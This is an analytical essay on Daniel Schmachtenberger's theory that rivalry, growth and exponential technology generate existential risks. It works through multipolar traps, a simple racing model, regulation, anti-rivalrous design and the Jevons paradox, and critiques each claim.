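# Daniel Schmachtenberger's generator functions of existential risk

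## What the theory claims and the terms it uses

Daniel Schmachtenberger's theory of generator functions attempts to explain why modern civilization keeps producing dangers to its own survival. Its central claim is that nuclear war, ecological collapse, engineered pandemics and disaster from artificial intelligence (AI) share a few underlying causes, so a society that removes one danger but leaves the causes in place will soon face another. In the three-part version of the theory, these causes are rivalry between people and groups, growth on a finite planet, and technology whose power keeps multiplying.

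Overfishing is the simplest case. Suppose ten boats work one fishing ground. Landing an extra tonne of fish earns a boat 10 units of money but costs 20 in smaller catches later. All ten boats share that cost, at 2 each, so a boat is 8 better off for taking the extra tonne, whatever the other nine do. If all ten take it, each gains 10 and loses 20. A state deciding whether to build more nuclear warheads reasons in much the same way. Holding back looks dangerous if its rival builds, and building brings an advantage if its rival holds back. So both build, and both end up poorer and less safe. A company that suspects a competitor of skimping on safety work to reach a powerful AI system first has the same sort of reason to skimp on its own. Schmachtenberger discusses cases of this kind (trawlers, felled forests, nuclear states, AI weapons) in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, a podcast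 interview.

Schmachtenberger attributes problems as physically different as those involving fish, warheads and software to one arrangement of incentives. That arrangement does not always end badly, since shops that undercut one another's prices face the same incentives and their customers gain. Incentives alone therefore cannot explain catastrophe, so the theory also needs claims about how powerful the technology is and how much damage the planet can absorb.

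### Schmachtenberger and his sources

Schmachtenberger is a founder of the Civilization Research Institute, a US nonprofit that works to prevent civilizational risks, and of its publication, the Consilience Project. According to Sloww, a website that collects his sayings, his parents taught him at home with no fixed curriculum. He has worked in functional medicine, biotechnology and education. His theory of generator functions exists mainly in short web texts and hours-long interviews, rather than in a single definitive work. Some of the interviews have drawn hundreds of thousands of views. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Civilization Research Institute*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, also mentions white papers that the institute circulates privately.

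This makes it hard to tell exactly what he believes. The interviews are the most reliable record of his own words, but he was speaking without preparation, and neither he nor the show revised the Jim Rutt transcript. The written articles are more careful but less clearly his. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* explains that the group credits every article to its members collectively so that readers will judge the content and not the author. The list of causes also changes. An undated text on his blog, Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, lists two, while the notes to a later podcast, Your Undivided Attention's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), list three.

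### The main terms

A catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm on a global scale. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Schmachtenberger tends to treat the two as one, and the blog text makes a single claim about all existential and catastrophic risks that humans cause. But humanity could survive a war that killed hundreds of millions of people, so showing that rivalry leads to such wars would not show that it leads to extinction. The claim does not cover asteroids or supervolcanoes, because humans do not cause them.

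Rivalrous dynamics are situations in which one party can get ahead by making others worse off, or by damaging something they all share, such as a river or the atmosphere. In the Jim Rutt interview, Schmachtenberger counts a person, company or country as playing a rivalrous game even if it only reserves the right to win by making someone else worse off, which includes nearly every firm and every state with an army. The opposite is an anti-rivalrous arrangement, in which one party's gain increases the gains of the others. His model for this is the body, where the heart and lungs do not compete for blood or hoard it.

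A multipolar trap is a situation in which each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off if everyone does it. If *n* parties split a harm of size *c* equally, and the party that causes it gains *b*, the trap exists whenever *b* is larger than *c*/*n* but smaller than *c*. In the fishing ground example, *b* is 10, *c*/*n* is 2 and *c* is 20. As the number of parties grows, *c*/*n* shrinks, so a smaller private gain is enough to create the trap. Arms races need a different calculation, because much of what one side gains is what the other loses, but the parties still end up with an outcome none of them wanted. Schmachtenberger uses the term for all such cases. He very probably got it from the blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch".

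Exponential technology is technology whose power, reach or speed of improvement multiplies over time. In mathematics, exponential growth means growth by a constant factor in each period, so something that doubles every ten years is 1,024 times larger after a century. Schmachtenberger uses the word more loosely. The 2021 podcast notes define exponential technology as technology that makes better versions of itself, which fits computing and perhaps AI. In the Jim Rutt interview, the worry is often that drones or gene editing will give small groups the destructive capacity that only states used to have. These are different trends, since a cheap drone does not improve itself, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

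The finite substrate is the limited physical and living base that an economy depends on, such as soil, climate, minerals and fisheries. This term has also broadened over time. In the podcast Your Undivided Attention, it includes human attention, which advertisers and social media companies compete to use up.

A generator function is Schmachtenberger's term for an underlying cause, such as rivalry, that keeps producing new catastrophic risks. It is unrelated to the "generating function" of mathematics, which is a formula for calculating every term of a sequence. Identifying rivalry as a cause doesn't let anyone calculate the next catastrophic risk or its probability. Civilization Emerging's *How Not to Go Extinct* records his best-known sentence as "Rivalrous dynamics multiplied by exponential tech self terminate." "Multiplied" is figurative and means that the two make each other worse. To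 self-terminate is to destroy the conditions of one's own survival.

If the generator functions stay in place, Schmachtenberger tells Rutt, averting one particular war or AI disaster leaves little time before the next threat appears. His institute, the Civilization Research Institute, has since taken a harder line. Its *Reality Check* (2025) argues that there is no historical precedent for a strategy adequate to the present risks, and that the standard ways of solving problems are among the main causes of the trouble. Much of its evidence is that fossil fuel use, pesticide use, the number of animals in factory farms and similar totals kept rising while people worked to reduce them. This is weak evidence for so strong a conclusion, because it doesn't show how much faster the totals would have risen without those efforts. The claim about precedent is also in tension with the 2021 podcast notes,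 which say that the superpowers did manage the risk of global destruction through nuclear deterrence and the institutions built after the Second World War, at least while there were few nuclear powers.

### Where the word "metacrisis" comes from

Schmachtenberger usually calls the whole predicament the metacrisis, an idea that predates his use of the word. *The Predicament of Mankind* (1970), a research proposal by the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, educators and business leaders, listed 49 "continuous critical problems", from population growth to an obsolete system of world trade. It called these interconnected problems the "problematique", or "meta-system of problems". According to an overview essay titled *Metacrisis*, David Lane and Sander van der Leeuw first used "meta-crisis" in roughly the present sense in a 2011 paper that traced the financial, energy and climate crises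 to the way society organizes innovation. Van der Leeuw's talk *Complexity Perspectives in Innovation and Social Change* (2011) similarly argues that innovation produced the threat to sustainability, and that a sustainable society will need more innovation, of a different kind. The word became more popular after it appeared in 2015 in *Metatheory for the 21st Century*, which brought together two schools of philosophy, critical realism and integral theory. Its editors wanted a term that covered people's beliefs and sense of meaning as well as the outward crises. Schmachtenberger was close to this circle through his colleague Zak Stein, a philosopher of education who had contributed a chapter. He shifted the emphasis to incentives and to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose.

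That shift made the claim much bolder. The Club of Rome thought that observation could not fully reveal the web of causes behind its 49 problems, and it saw the danger in how the problems interact. Schmachtenberger says that a few causes lie behind them all. People usually draw the same distinction between a polycrisis, a set of crises that worsen one another, and a metacrisis. Life Itself's *From Polycrisis to Metacrisis* compares the polycrisis to symptoms and the metacrisis to the illness.

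Some writers use "metacrisis" to mean something other than incentives. *Mapping an Ecology of Integrative Approaches to Addressing the Meta-Crisis* (Nørgaard, Hedlund and Meglin, 2025) includes a crisis of public understanding and a crisis of meaning along with climate change and nuclear war. In *Prefixing the World*, the writer Jonathan Rowson defines the metacrisis as a threat to truth, beauty and goodness that comes from misunderstanding and misvaluing reality. Schmachtenberger sometimes also traces the problem to how people understand the world. The blog text attributes its two generator functions to a deeper fault, which is that science has given people a sound theory of what causes what, but they have no equally sound theory of how to choose. In a 2022 interview on The Great Simplification, a podcast about energy and the economy, he took up the physicist David Bohm's view that people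 wrongly see themselves as separate from the whole they belong to, and called this "the generator function of the generator function". This may be true, but it is much harder to test than a claim about incentives. An economist can compare what a fishing crew earns by restraint with what it earns by overfishing, but there is no comparable way to measure fragmented perception and show that it came first.

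### Two bad futures and the third attractor

Schmachtenberger borrows the term "attractor" from dynamical systems, the mathematics of things that change over time, to describe where all this leads. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. He thinks civilization is heading for one of two attractors. The 2021 podcast notes call them "chaos" and "oppression". *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022), the Consilience Project's introduction to one of his filmed conversations, describes them as chaotic breakdown and authoritarian control. The institute's 2025 paper refers to catastrophic risks and "control dystopias".

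The first future is uncontrolled catastrophe. Nobody manages to restrain competitive races or the depletion of resources, and a war, an engineered disease or an ecological failure sets off further disasters.

The second grows out of efforts to prevent the first. Law works by threatening punishment, and Schmachtenberger points out to Rutt that the threat fails against a state with nuclear weapons. It would also fail against one person with a biological weapon set to go off when that person dies. If many people could acquire such weapons, a government might conclude that its only defence was to watch everyone all the time and take dangerous capacities away in advance. Schmachtenberger gives China as his example of a state on this path. P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* includes a summary by Benjamin Life, a later interpreter,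 who adds that people who try to escape central control by weakening it make chaos more likely again.

Oppression may not be a stable outcome in its own right. In the Jim Rutt interview, Schmachtenberger predicts that a surveillance state would fail as well, because tight control from above stifles innovation and leaves the state unable to adapt to changing conditions. On that view, there is one bad outcome that can be reached in two ways. The prediction is doubtful, because he offers little evidence for it and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no rival to fall behind.

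The "third attractor" is his name for a stable future that avoids both. It has to restrain the races and protect what everyone shares without concentrating power in a few hands. In the 2021 notes, the oversight that markets and governments now fail to provide would come from thoroughly educated citizens, using technology designed to serve them. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, a later essay, lists Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy among his examples of a first step. It adds that the third future counts as an attractor, and not just as a utopia, only if the present system could develop into it.

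That condition is demanding, and Schmachtenberger's own reasoning makes it harder to meet. According to the overview essay, he holds that changing culture will achieve little if the underlying incentives stay the same, since a company that becomes wise and careful loses its market to one that does not. Yet the third attractor depends on a cultural change that would have to spread among people still living under the old incentives. He also tells Rutt that he knows of no model that would work while private property remains. Rutt, who is sympathetic, calls the positive side of the programme a very rough sketch.

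Schmachtenberger's account of the causes could be right even if his proposed solution is vague. His short list of causes explains "all" the major risks only if no serious risk arises from something else, such as an honest mistake or a single person's malice. He also says that a civilization that keeps its rivalries will destroy itself, not merely that it might, although rivals have sometimes agreed to limit their weapons. Growth may not be a separate cause if firms and states expand mainly because they fear falling behind one another. AI could be one more danger among the rest, or an accelerant that speeds up the rivalry, the growth and the technology together.

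## The argument that rivalry with ever stronger technology destroys itself

Schmachtenberger's best-known sentence, that rivalry multiplied by exponential technology self-terminates, compresses an argument that he makes at length only in interviews. Its steps are these:

1. Animals that prey on one another also evolve together, so none gets far ahead of the rest.
2. Humans gain power from tools, which improve far faster than other living things can adapt.
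3. Rivals copy one another's tools, so no lead lasts and everyone's power keeps rising.
4. People who use that power to get ahead harm their rivals or something they all share.
5. The world is finite and can absorb only so much harm.

He concludes that the harm will eventually exceed the limit unless people give up rivalry, because he thinks nobody can stop the technology.

### Why tools upset the balance

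The comparison with animals appears in his interview with Jim Rutt, which went out on August 12, 2019, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *EP7 Daniel Schmachtenberger and the Evolution of Technology* (2019). A copying error in the genes is about as likely to happen in a gazelle as in a lion. If one lion runs slightly faster than the others, it catches the slower gazelles, the faster ones survive to breed, and the herd speeds up in turn. A lion and a gazelle are enemies, but each species depends on the other and keeps pace with it. Power is also fairly even within a species. In the conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger puts the strongest lion at no more than about twice the ordinary one, while a president with nuclear weapons can kill billions or trillions of times more than a private citizen can. (Trillions cannot be literal, with about eight billion people alive.)

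In a 2022 interview on The Great Simplification, he explains how tools let humans become better hunters faster than their prey could adapt. A chimpanzee can try several rocks and keep the one that cuts best. A human who understands how hardness and edge angle affect cutting can make a sharper one and then fix it to a shaft. People can build each improvement on the last and make many in one lifetime, while mammoths depended on chance mutations. Tools also removed the usual consequence of overhunting. A polar bear cannot leave the Arctic when food runs out, but people with spears, fire and clothes moved on and overhunted the next place.

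This simplifies the biology, and Schmachtenberger has mentioned an exception himself. In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that a species moved to a new environment can devastate it, because nothing there evolved alongside it. So balance depends on a long shared history, and without that history it can fail even when no tools are involved. This fits his argument quite well, since hunters with a new weapon resemble an invasive species. But hunters can notice the damage they do, and in a 2023 interview on The Great Simplification, he suggests that some early peoples did, and learned restraint after driving large animals to extinction. If so, superior power makes ruin possible but not inevitable, and something else has to explain why the restraint didn't spread.

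### Why no lead lasts

He attributes this to restrained groups losing to unrestrained ones. In the 2023 interview he imagines two peoples when the plough appeared. One refuses to castrate and whip a buffalo because it believes in the animal's spirit. The other yokes the buffalo, grows more food, has more children, gets through the bad winters and wins the next war. He calls such a technology "obligate", meaning that anyone who goes without it loses to those who use it. He admits that events did not follow this exact course anywhere, so the story illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence that the mechanism decided history.

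The winners must also keep inventing to stay ahead. As soon as a group uses a new weapon or a cheaper method of production, its rivals see it, work out how it was done and improve on it, so no single invention gives a lasting advantage. As a result, the power of all the rivals keeps growing.

The argument works even if no rival ever dominates the others. A new tool upsets the balance of power, and rivals restore it by copying the tool. Two armies with machine guns may be as evenly matched as two with spears, but they can do far more damage to each other and to the country they fight over. Forests, fish, bystanders and people not yet born cannot copy the new tool, so they are in the position of the gazelle.

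The argument depends on how fast rivals copy each other's technology, which varies a great deal. Copying a smartphone app takes weeks, but more than eighty years after the first nuclear weapon, only nine states have any, partly because of treaties. Rutt mentions network effects as another exception, since a service that grows more useful as more people join it can hold its lead for a long time.

### From power to harm

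In an interview on the podcast Future Thinkers, Schmachtenberger says rivals harm both one another and what they share. They harm one another directly, because one side's win is the other's loss. They harm what they share by using up scarce resources, polluting, and spreading false information to protect what they know. In the Rutt interview, he says that a company or a spy agency gains by hiding what it has learned and misleading its competitors, so the people who would have to agree on a way out of the race have less and less reason to believe one another.

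In *Nonzero*, the writer Robert Wright takes the more hopeful view that history favours groups whose members cooperate to their mutual benefit. Schmachtenberger accepts part of this in the 2022 interview, but replies that cooperation grew within groups largely because it helped them win wars against other groups. He adds that an arrangement in which every human gains may still harm forests and fisheries.

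This step is still shaky because his broad definition of rivalry includes competition that only does good, such as two bakeries each trying to bake better bread. He could limit the term to contests in which one side must lose. Rivalry would then be harmful by definition, but he would have to show that most competition between firms and states is of this kind. On Future Thinkers he says that nearly all economic activity does some harm somewhere along the supply chain. That may well be true, but it does not follow that the harm outweighs the good or keeps growing.

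Growth matters because of the argument's last step. Suppose harm doubles every ten years and in a century will exceed what the world can absorb. If the world can in fact absorb ten times as much, harm will pass the limit only 33 years later. This is the best part of the argument, because when something really does double at a steady rate, not knowing the exact limit hardly matters.

The argument works only if harm doubles, but the earlier steps establish only that power does. If power doubles every ten years and people halve the harm they do with each unit of it over the same period, total harm doesn't grow. Cleaner engines and safer reactors are attempts to reduce harm in this way. Schmachtenberger expects such attempts to fail under rivalry, but that is a claim about incentives and needs its own support. Weapons complicate the calculation further, because a missile destroys nothing until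 it is fired, so the danger depends on how likely someone is to fire it in a given year.

### A small model of the race

Schmachtenberger offers no equations, and the following model is not his. It is a simple illustration of what his argument needs. Each of *n* actors, which could be firms or states, chooses whether to race. Racing brings the racer a gain of *b* and does a harm of *c* to every actor, including the racer. (In the fishing example *c* stood for the total harm. Here it is the harm to each actor, so the total is *nc*.)

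Racing changes an actor's own result by *b* − *c*, whatever the others do, so an actor is better off racing whenever *b* is larger than *c*. If all *n* actors race, each gets *b* − *nc*, which is a loss whenever *nc* is larger than *b*. The table gives three cases with ten actors.

| | Gain to a racer (*b*) | Harm to each actor (*c*) | Result for a lone racer | Result for each if all ten race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
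| Starting point | 3 | 1 | +2 | −7 |
| Gain and harm both ten times larger | 30 | 10 | +20 | −70 |
| Only the harm grows | 3 | 4 | −1 | −37 |

The middle row is the world as Schmachtenberger describes it. Technology has multiplied everything by ten, including the temptation to race and the size of the disaster. In the bottom row, the technology is so dangerous that it harms its own user more than it benefits them. An actor would lose by racing even if no one else raced, so one that understood the situation would not race, even without a treaty or moral improvement.

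Stronger technology therefore does not lead to ruin by itself, even among selfish rivals. The argument depends on an unstated premise that the private gains from racing grow at least as fast as the private harm, or that the actors misjudge the harm. The gains probably do grow that fast for most pollution, because a factory owner suffers so little of the damage. This is much less obvious for an engineered virus that would kill the people who released it, or for a nuclear war.

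Fear can also keep a race going. If an actor that stays out while others race loses a further 2, because it is defenceless or out of business, then in the bottom row racing makes it 1 worse off and staying out makes it 2 worse off. Each actor will therefore race if it expects the others to, but has no reason to start if nobody else is racing. To avoid a race, the ten actors need only be confident that the others will hold back, whereas in the top row each would gain by racing even if it were certain of that. Schmachtenberger describes nuclear deterrence in much this way in the 2023 interview, saying that the superpowers arranged matters so that "winning equals losing" and that neither then wanted to strike first.

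### Why the less careful get ahead

Schmachtenberger expects people to misjudge the harm because competition rewards those who do, and he says that as a result "the more ethical players have less influence". His example in the 2022 interview is an AI system that works out how proteins fold, which might help to cure cancer but might also help someone design a biological weapon. A developer who stops to study the second possibility spends time and money on it. A competitor who dismisses it reaches the market first, attracts the users and investment, and can then spend some of the proceeds on lobbying, so the people who took the risk least seriously help to write the rules about it. A developer who concludes that no safe version exists has nothing to sell and little influence over anyone who disagrees.

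Limited liability makes this worse, because a company may pay a fine for the damage while its directors keep their gains. The people who decide therefore face less harm than the company or the public does. Careful developers can also add to the problem. If they think someone worse is going to build the system anyway, they may decide that the responsible course is to cut corners and get there first.

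In the model, a little misjudgement is enough to make someone race. Nobody should race in the bottom row, but if ten developers estimate the harm with errors in both directions, any who put it below 3 will go ahead. Their estimates can be right on average and still lead one developer to race. That developer loses 1, and each of the other nine loses 4.

This is a good answer to the problem of the hidden premise, but it holds less widely than Schmachtenberger thinks. He says in a 2023 interview that markets have always worked this way. Yet in the Rutt interview he complains that American drug trials cost about a billion dollars, and a drug company cannot get ahead of its competitors by skipping them. The law makes every company wait, so none of them loses its place in the market by being cautious. Quick harm also weakens the argument. If a careless product injures its buyers within weeks, the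 maker loses customers and faces lawsuits before it has grown rich enough to influence anybody. The bias towards opportunity should be strongest where the harm comes late, falls on strangers, or arrives all at once with no earlier accidents to learn from. Climate change and engineered pandemics fit that description. Advanced AI may fit it too, and the companies racing to build it are under the same pressure.

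### Could regulation stop the race?

In 2019, Rutt suggested to Schmachtenberger that if the law can make drug companies wait, perhaps it can do the same for everyone else, though he said he was playing the sceptic and not necessarily giving his own view. Governments could make polluters pay for the damage they do, and societies could manage shared resources in the ways the political scientist Elinor Ostrom had studied. A government could use about a dozen powerful rules instead of many detailed ones. Rutt proposed a carbon tax of $50 a ton that would rise by $10 a year for 15 years, to $200, and a 200 percent tax on advertising. The United States could limit the influence of money on politics, by constitutional amendment if necessary, to protect these measures from the industries they would hurt.

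Schmachtenberger replied that this was formally impossible. He agreed that markets need governments, because no market can get itself out of a multipolar trap. But he argued that governments are stuck in traps of their own.

One of these is between states. A country that taxes carbon makes its goods more expensive than those of a country that does not. Rutt suggested a border tariff equal to the tax the exporter had avoided, so that Chinese manufacturers, for example, would gain much less by polluting. Schmachtenberger answered that Brazil or Russia might buy the Chinese goods instead. China would then keep growing, the countries with the tax would fall behind, and their voters would demand that the tax be repealed.

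The other trap is inside each state, where he thinks economic power is more fundamental than law. An industry that stands to lose from a law can fund the campaigns of politicians who oppose the law, hide the payments offshore, or threaten to move its headquarters abroad. Politicians who won under the existing system would have to approve any reform of campaign finance. Rutt offered some support for this by citing the economist Mancur Olson's book *The Logic of Collective Action*, which explains why a small group with a lot at stake usually organizes better than a large group whose members each have little at stake.

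He added that law stops working against those who can't be threatened with punishment, such as nuclear-armed states and, perhaps soon, small groups with similarly powerful weapons.

These obstacles are serious, but they do not amount to a formal impossibility. A proof would have to show that no set of rules could work under its stated assumptions, and one working counterexample would refute it. Schmachtenberger gives several. In 2022 he says that states can prevent most multipolar traps within their borders, and cites national parks, where police keep out loggers who would profit from the trees, as well as restrictions on smoking and on the gases that damaged the ozone layer. In 2023 he adds the Sabbath, which kept ambitious people from working seven days a week and forcing everyone else to do the same.

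He replies that these cases differ in kind, because tobacco was one industry, while every industry and every army uses energy. That is a good reason to expect a much harder fight over carbon, but the difference is still one of degree. On relations between states, he has more or less conceded the point. He said in 2022 that an agreement between the United States and China alone would be enough to move the rest of the world, and in 2023 that agreement is a way out of a multipolar trap, though hard to reach and verify.

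The model also suggests that regulators can succeed without perfect control. In the top row, each racer does 9 in total harm to the other actors, but a penalty of slightly more than 2 is enough to make racing unprofitable. Rutt's tariff could reduce the gain from polluting even if some trade went elsewhere. The European Union has since adopted a charge of this kind, which applies to steel, cement and a few other goods imported from January 2026. This shows that a large group of democracies can enact such a charge, but not that it will change how other countries make steel.

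Schmachtenberger does establish a narrower point, that if some actors gain by racing and nobody can penalize them, rules that bind everyone else will not stop the race. This is close to a formal result, and it applies fully to a national government acting alone on a global problem. It applies less well to nuclear-armed states, which nobody can coerce but which may restrain themselves for fear of the consequences. It is most worrying in the case of a small group that wants to cause a catastrophe, since it has no interest in an agreement and may not fear punishment.

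The claim that economic power always defeats law also raises a problem for Schmachtenberger's own remedy, which would do away with much private property. If industries can block a carbon tax, they can surely block a change that threatens them far more. At this point in the interview, Rutt agreed to suppose that the present system offered no way out and asked what should replace it.

### Anti-rivalry and shared transport

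Schmachtenberger's answer is to change what people stand to gain. A privately owned car is rivalrous in his terms, because the owner's possession keeps others from using it. Supermarket trolleys are non-rivalrous, because the shop has enough for its busiest hour, so one customer's use doesn't affect another's and nobody needs to own one. An arrangement is anti-rivalrous only if one person's gain makes the others better off.

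He applies this to transport. A community would share enough vehicles for the busiest hour, plus some spares for maintenance. He thinks this would take about a twentieth of the vehicles that exist now. Since nobody would be trying to sell replacements, engineers could design the vehicles to last and upgrade them part by part. The community would run the fleet through something like a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no company like Uber could profit from it.

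The fleet is still only non-rivalrous, like the trolleys. The anti-rivalrous part comes from what people do with it. Someone who has free use of transport, workshops and studios no longer needs to earn money to pay for them, and can spend the time making music or inventing things. Everybody else then has better music and inventions, so each person has a selfish reason to want the others to do well.

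The figure of a twentieth looks too low. It matches the common estimate that a private car is in use about 5 percent of the time, but that is an average over day and night. If 15 percent of cars are on the road in the busiest hour, the shared fleet has to be at least three times as large, unless people also share rides. The vehicles also become rivalrous again whenever there are too few for everyone who wants one.

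A deeper problem is that useful work often leaves the person who does it worse off. In the model, anti-rivalry turns the harm *c* into a benefit. If an action gives the person who takes it 3 and also gives all ten people 1 each, everyone will take it, each will end up with 13, and nobody needs a regulator. But if the worker loses 3 and the work gives all ten people 1 each, a person who works alone ends up 2 worse off, although each would be 7 better off if all ten worked. This is the original trap with the signs reversed, and each person waits for the others to begin. Schmachtenberger expects people to create for its own sake once possessions no longer bring status, which is believable for the musicians but less so for the people who clean the vehicles.

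Some people would also take advantage of the rest. Rutt pointed out that perhaps 1 percent of people are sociopaths, and that they are drawn to power. Schmachtenberger compares such a person to a cancer cell. The body can usually contain a cancer cell because it affects only its neighbours, but technology lets one person reach everyone. He proposes that people live in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone else, with open accounts, so that nobody can cheat unseen or become dangerous in isolation. He regards this as mutual care, but it is also surveillance, by many people rather than by one government.

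On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Thom raises a related doubt in response to *the root cause*, a fictional dialogue about the metacrisis. Thom accepts that culture affects how cooperative people are, but argues that the game theory does not depend on how most people behave. If so, persuading the majority to be generous would not be enough.

Schmachtenberger's allies in the Game B movement want to replace the present competitive order. According to The Portal Wiki's *On Avoiding Apocalypses* (2020), they are betting that a second evolutionarily stable strategy exists, one without conflict or rivalry. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, the few who try something else do worse. Open accounts might ensure that rivalrous members of an anti-rivalrous society do worse, but they would not protect the society from an outside army.

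Schmachtenberger wants to win outsiders over by having a small group build the new system first, solve problems that other societies cannot, and give the solutions away. He thinks nobody could use the system's methods as a weapon, because a society that adopted them would lose its reasons to fight. But his reply to *Nonzero* gives a reason to doubt this. If the groups that cooperated well internally were the ones that won wars, a society could adopt the new methods at home and use the added strength against its neighbours. The plan needs some way to prevent that, and he does not describe one to Rutt.

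## Growth, fragility and the claim that the list is complete

A civilization that ended rivalry could still fail. A farming society without rivals, for example, can exhaust its soil by taking more from it each year than is replenished. Schmachtenberger therefore names another cause of risk, in which complicated systems end up "subsuming" the complex systems they depend on. He means that people keep turning self-repairing living things into built things that cannot repair themselves, which makes both the built and living worlds more fragile.

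### Living systems and built ones

Schmachtenberger calls a system complex if it organizes and repairs itself, as a forest or a body does, and complicated if somebody designed and built it, like a laptop. His example on The Jim Rutt Show is a tree that becomes a plank and then part of a house. Unlike a forest, a house doesn't grow back after a fire, so somebody has to rebuild it. A growing economy converts more of the first kind of system into the second every year.

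He gives his fullest account in the Future Thinkers interview, where he traces the difference to evolution and design. Species that evolve together come to live on one another's waste, so it doesn't pile up in a forest. A designer has a few goals and can ignore effects outside them. He says nobody who designed his computer considered his eyesight, his posture or the places its metals came from.

Materials therefore pass through the economy in what he calls an open loop, never returning to where they started. Stocks of forests, fish and oil run down when people take them faster than nature replaces them, and carbon dioxide, plastic and fertilizer pile up when people release them faster than nature absorbs them. Closing the loop would deal with both problems. For instance, a farmer who returns manure to the field buys less fertilizer, and less of it washes into the river.

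Trade adds to the fragility. Schmachtenberger says that making his computer involved six continents, so a breakdown in one region can stop production in all the others. Meanwhile, ecosystems are losing the species diversity that helped them recover from shocks.

The distinction between complex and complicated is useful but less clear-cut than Schmachtenberger makes it. Nature leaves loops open too. Coal is the remains of plants that never fully rotted, and atmospheric oxygen began as a microbial waste product that was poisonous to much of the life of the time. Some human arrangements also repair themselves. A town with builders and savings can rebuild its houses, even though a house can't rebuild itself. Schmachtenberger himself describes a market to Rutt as a system that works from the bottom up with no central plan, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that humans only know how to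 build complicated things. Trade spreads some shocks and absorbs others, since a country whose harvest fails can buy grain abroad. He offers no way to measure which effect is larger.

He also appeals to history. On Future Thinkers he names the Maya, Mesopotamia, Byzantium and Rome, and says that the early civilizations that have disappeared brought about their own end. Byzantium is an odd choice, because it fell to an Ottoman army. He tells Rutt that the difference today is that civilization is global, so no unaffected region would be left to carry on. He also cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, but Tainter's argument in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* is rather different. Tainter thought that societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and rules, and that each addition brings less benefit than the one before, until the whole structure is no longer worth maintaining.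 Tainter did not think that running out of resources was a sufficient explanation of collapse.

### Why efficiency may not help

Schmachtenberger doubts that greater efficiency would let an economy grow without taking more from the planet. So does Nate Hagens, who hosts a podcast on which the two have talked at length. Their reason is the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount people use. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865. Better steam engines needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power affordable for many new purposes, and Britain burned more coal.

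Whether this happens depends on how much new activity the saving leads to. Suppose a better engine cuts the fuel that cars need per kilometre by 20 percent. If people then drive 10 percent further because driving is cheaper, they use 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of the old amount, a saving of 12 percent. Total fuel use rises only if they drive more than 25 percent further. Economists call the fuel used by the extra driving the rebound, and the Jevons paradox occurs when the rebound is larger than the expected saving.

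Schmachtenberger talks as if this were the normal case. His reason, given in a May 2022 conversation on The Great Simplification, is that investors will accept even a 3 percent return if they can't find a better one. Every industry uses energy, so cheaper energy makes many more projects worthwhile. This is believable for a new source of power but less so for a refrigerator, since few households buy a second one just because the first is cheap to run. Hagens replies that people spend the money they save on other things that also use energy. But a dollar spent on a haircut uses much less energy than a dollar spent on electricity, so some of the energy saving usually remains.

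In a 2023 conversation on The Great Simplification, Hagens says that energy efficiency has risen by 36 percent since 1990, while energy use has risen by 63 percent. These figures imply an economy about 2.2 times its former size (1.36 × 1.63). Without the improvement in efficiency, the same growth would have raised energy use by 122 percent instead of 63 percent. Hagens could answer that much of the growth would not have happened without the gains in efficiency. The disagreement is then about how much of the growth those gains caused, which cannot be determined from the two totals because the world's population also grew by well over two billion in those years.

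The paradox is an argument against relying on efficiency alone. Both men think efficiency has some use. Hagens expects it to become very valuable once the economy is shrinking, and Schmachtenberger limits his claim to a pure market system. A government could also raise energy taxes as efficiency improved. Driving would then cost as much per kilometre as before, so drivers would have no new reason to go further.

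### Is growth built into money?

Schmachtenberger and Hagens also think the financial system would break if growth stopped. Schmachtenberger calls this an "embedded growth obligation". Hagens explains it with an imaginary bank that has $10 million in assets and lends Schmachtenberger $1 million to start a business. The bank creates the money by adding $1 million to his account, and it records his debt as a new asset. Each side of its books then totals $11 million, although the world contains no more coal or copper than before. Schmachtenberger has to repay the million plus 5 percent annual interest, but the bank created only the million. Hagens concludes that the economy has to grow to produce the interest.

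He is right about how banks lend, but the conclusion does not follow. The interest in his example is $50,000 a year. If the bank pays that out in wages and dividends, and the recipients spend it, the borrower can earn the same dollars back and use them for next year's interest. An economy of constant size could continue like this indefinitely. If the bank or its owners hold on to the money, borrowers will run short unless somebody takes out new loans.

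A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. Hagens says that governments and institutions plan on decades of growth at 2.5 to 3 percent a year. Companies have borrowed and pension funds have made promises on that assumption, so a sudden end to growth would leave many of them unable to pay. This gives politicians a strong reason to keep the economy growing, even if the arithmetic of interest does not require it. Hagens also says that the world's debt doubles every eight or nine years, while its GDP doubles only every 25 or so. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the GDP figure seems to be adjusted for inflation and debt totals usually aren't.

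Growth in money would matter less if it needed no energy or materials. Hagens puts the worldwide correlation between energy use and GDP at about 0.99 to 1, and expects 3 percent annual growth to double energy and material use within 25 to 30 years. His 2023 figures suggest a looser link. Energy use has risen 63 percent since 1990, or about 1.5 percent a year, which would double it in about 47 years. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.99, since two quantities can rise together while one grows much faster than the other. The slower rate only delays the problem, because energy use would still more than quadruple in a century.

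Some countries have increased GDP faster than energy use. Schmachtenberger calls such national figures bad accounting, because a rich country can move its dirtiest production abroad and import the goods. Hagens estimates that the average American uses fossil fuels equal to 57 barrels of oil a year, plus another 17 through imported goods. Figures that leave out imports make such a country look cleaner than it is, but the improvement they show could still be real.

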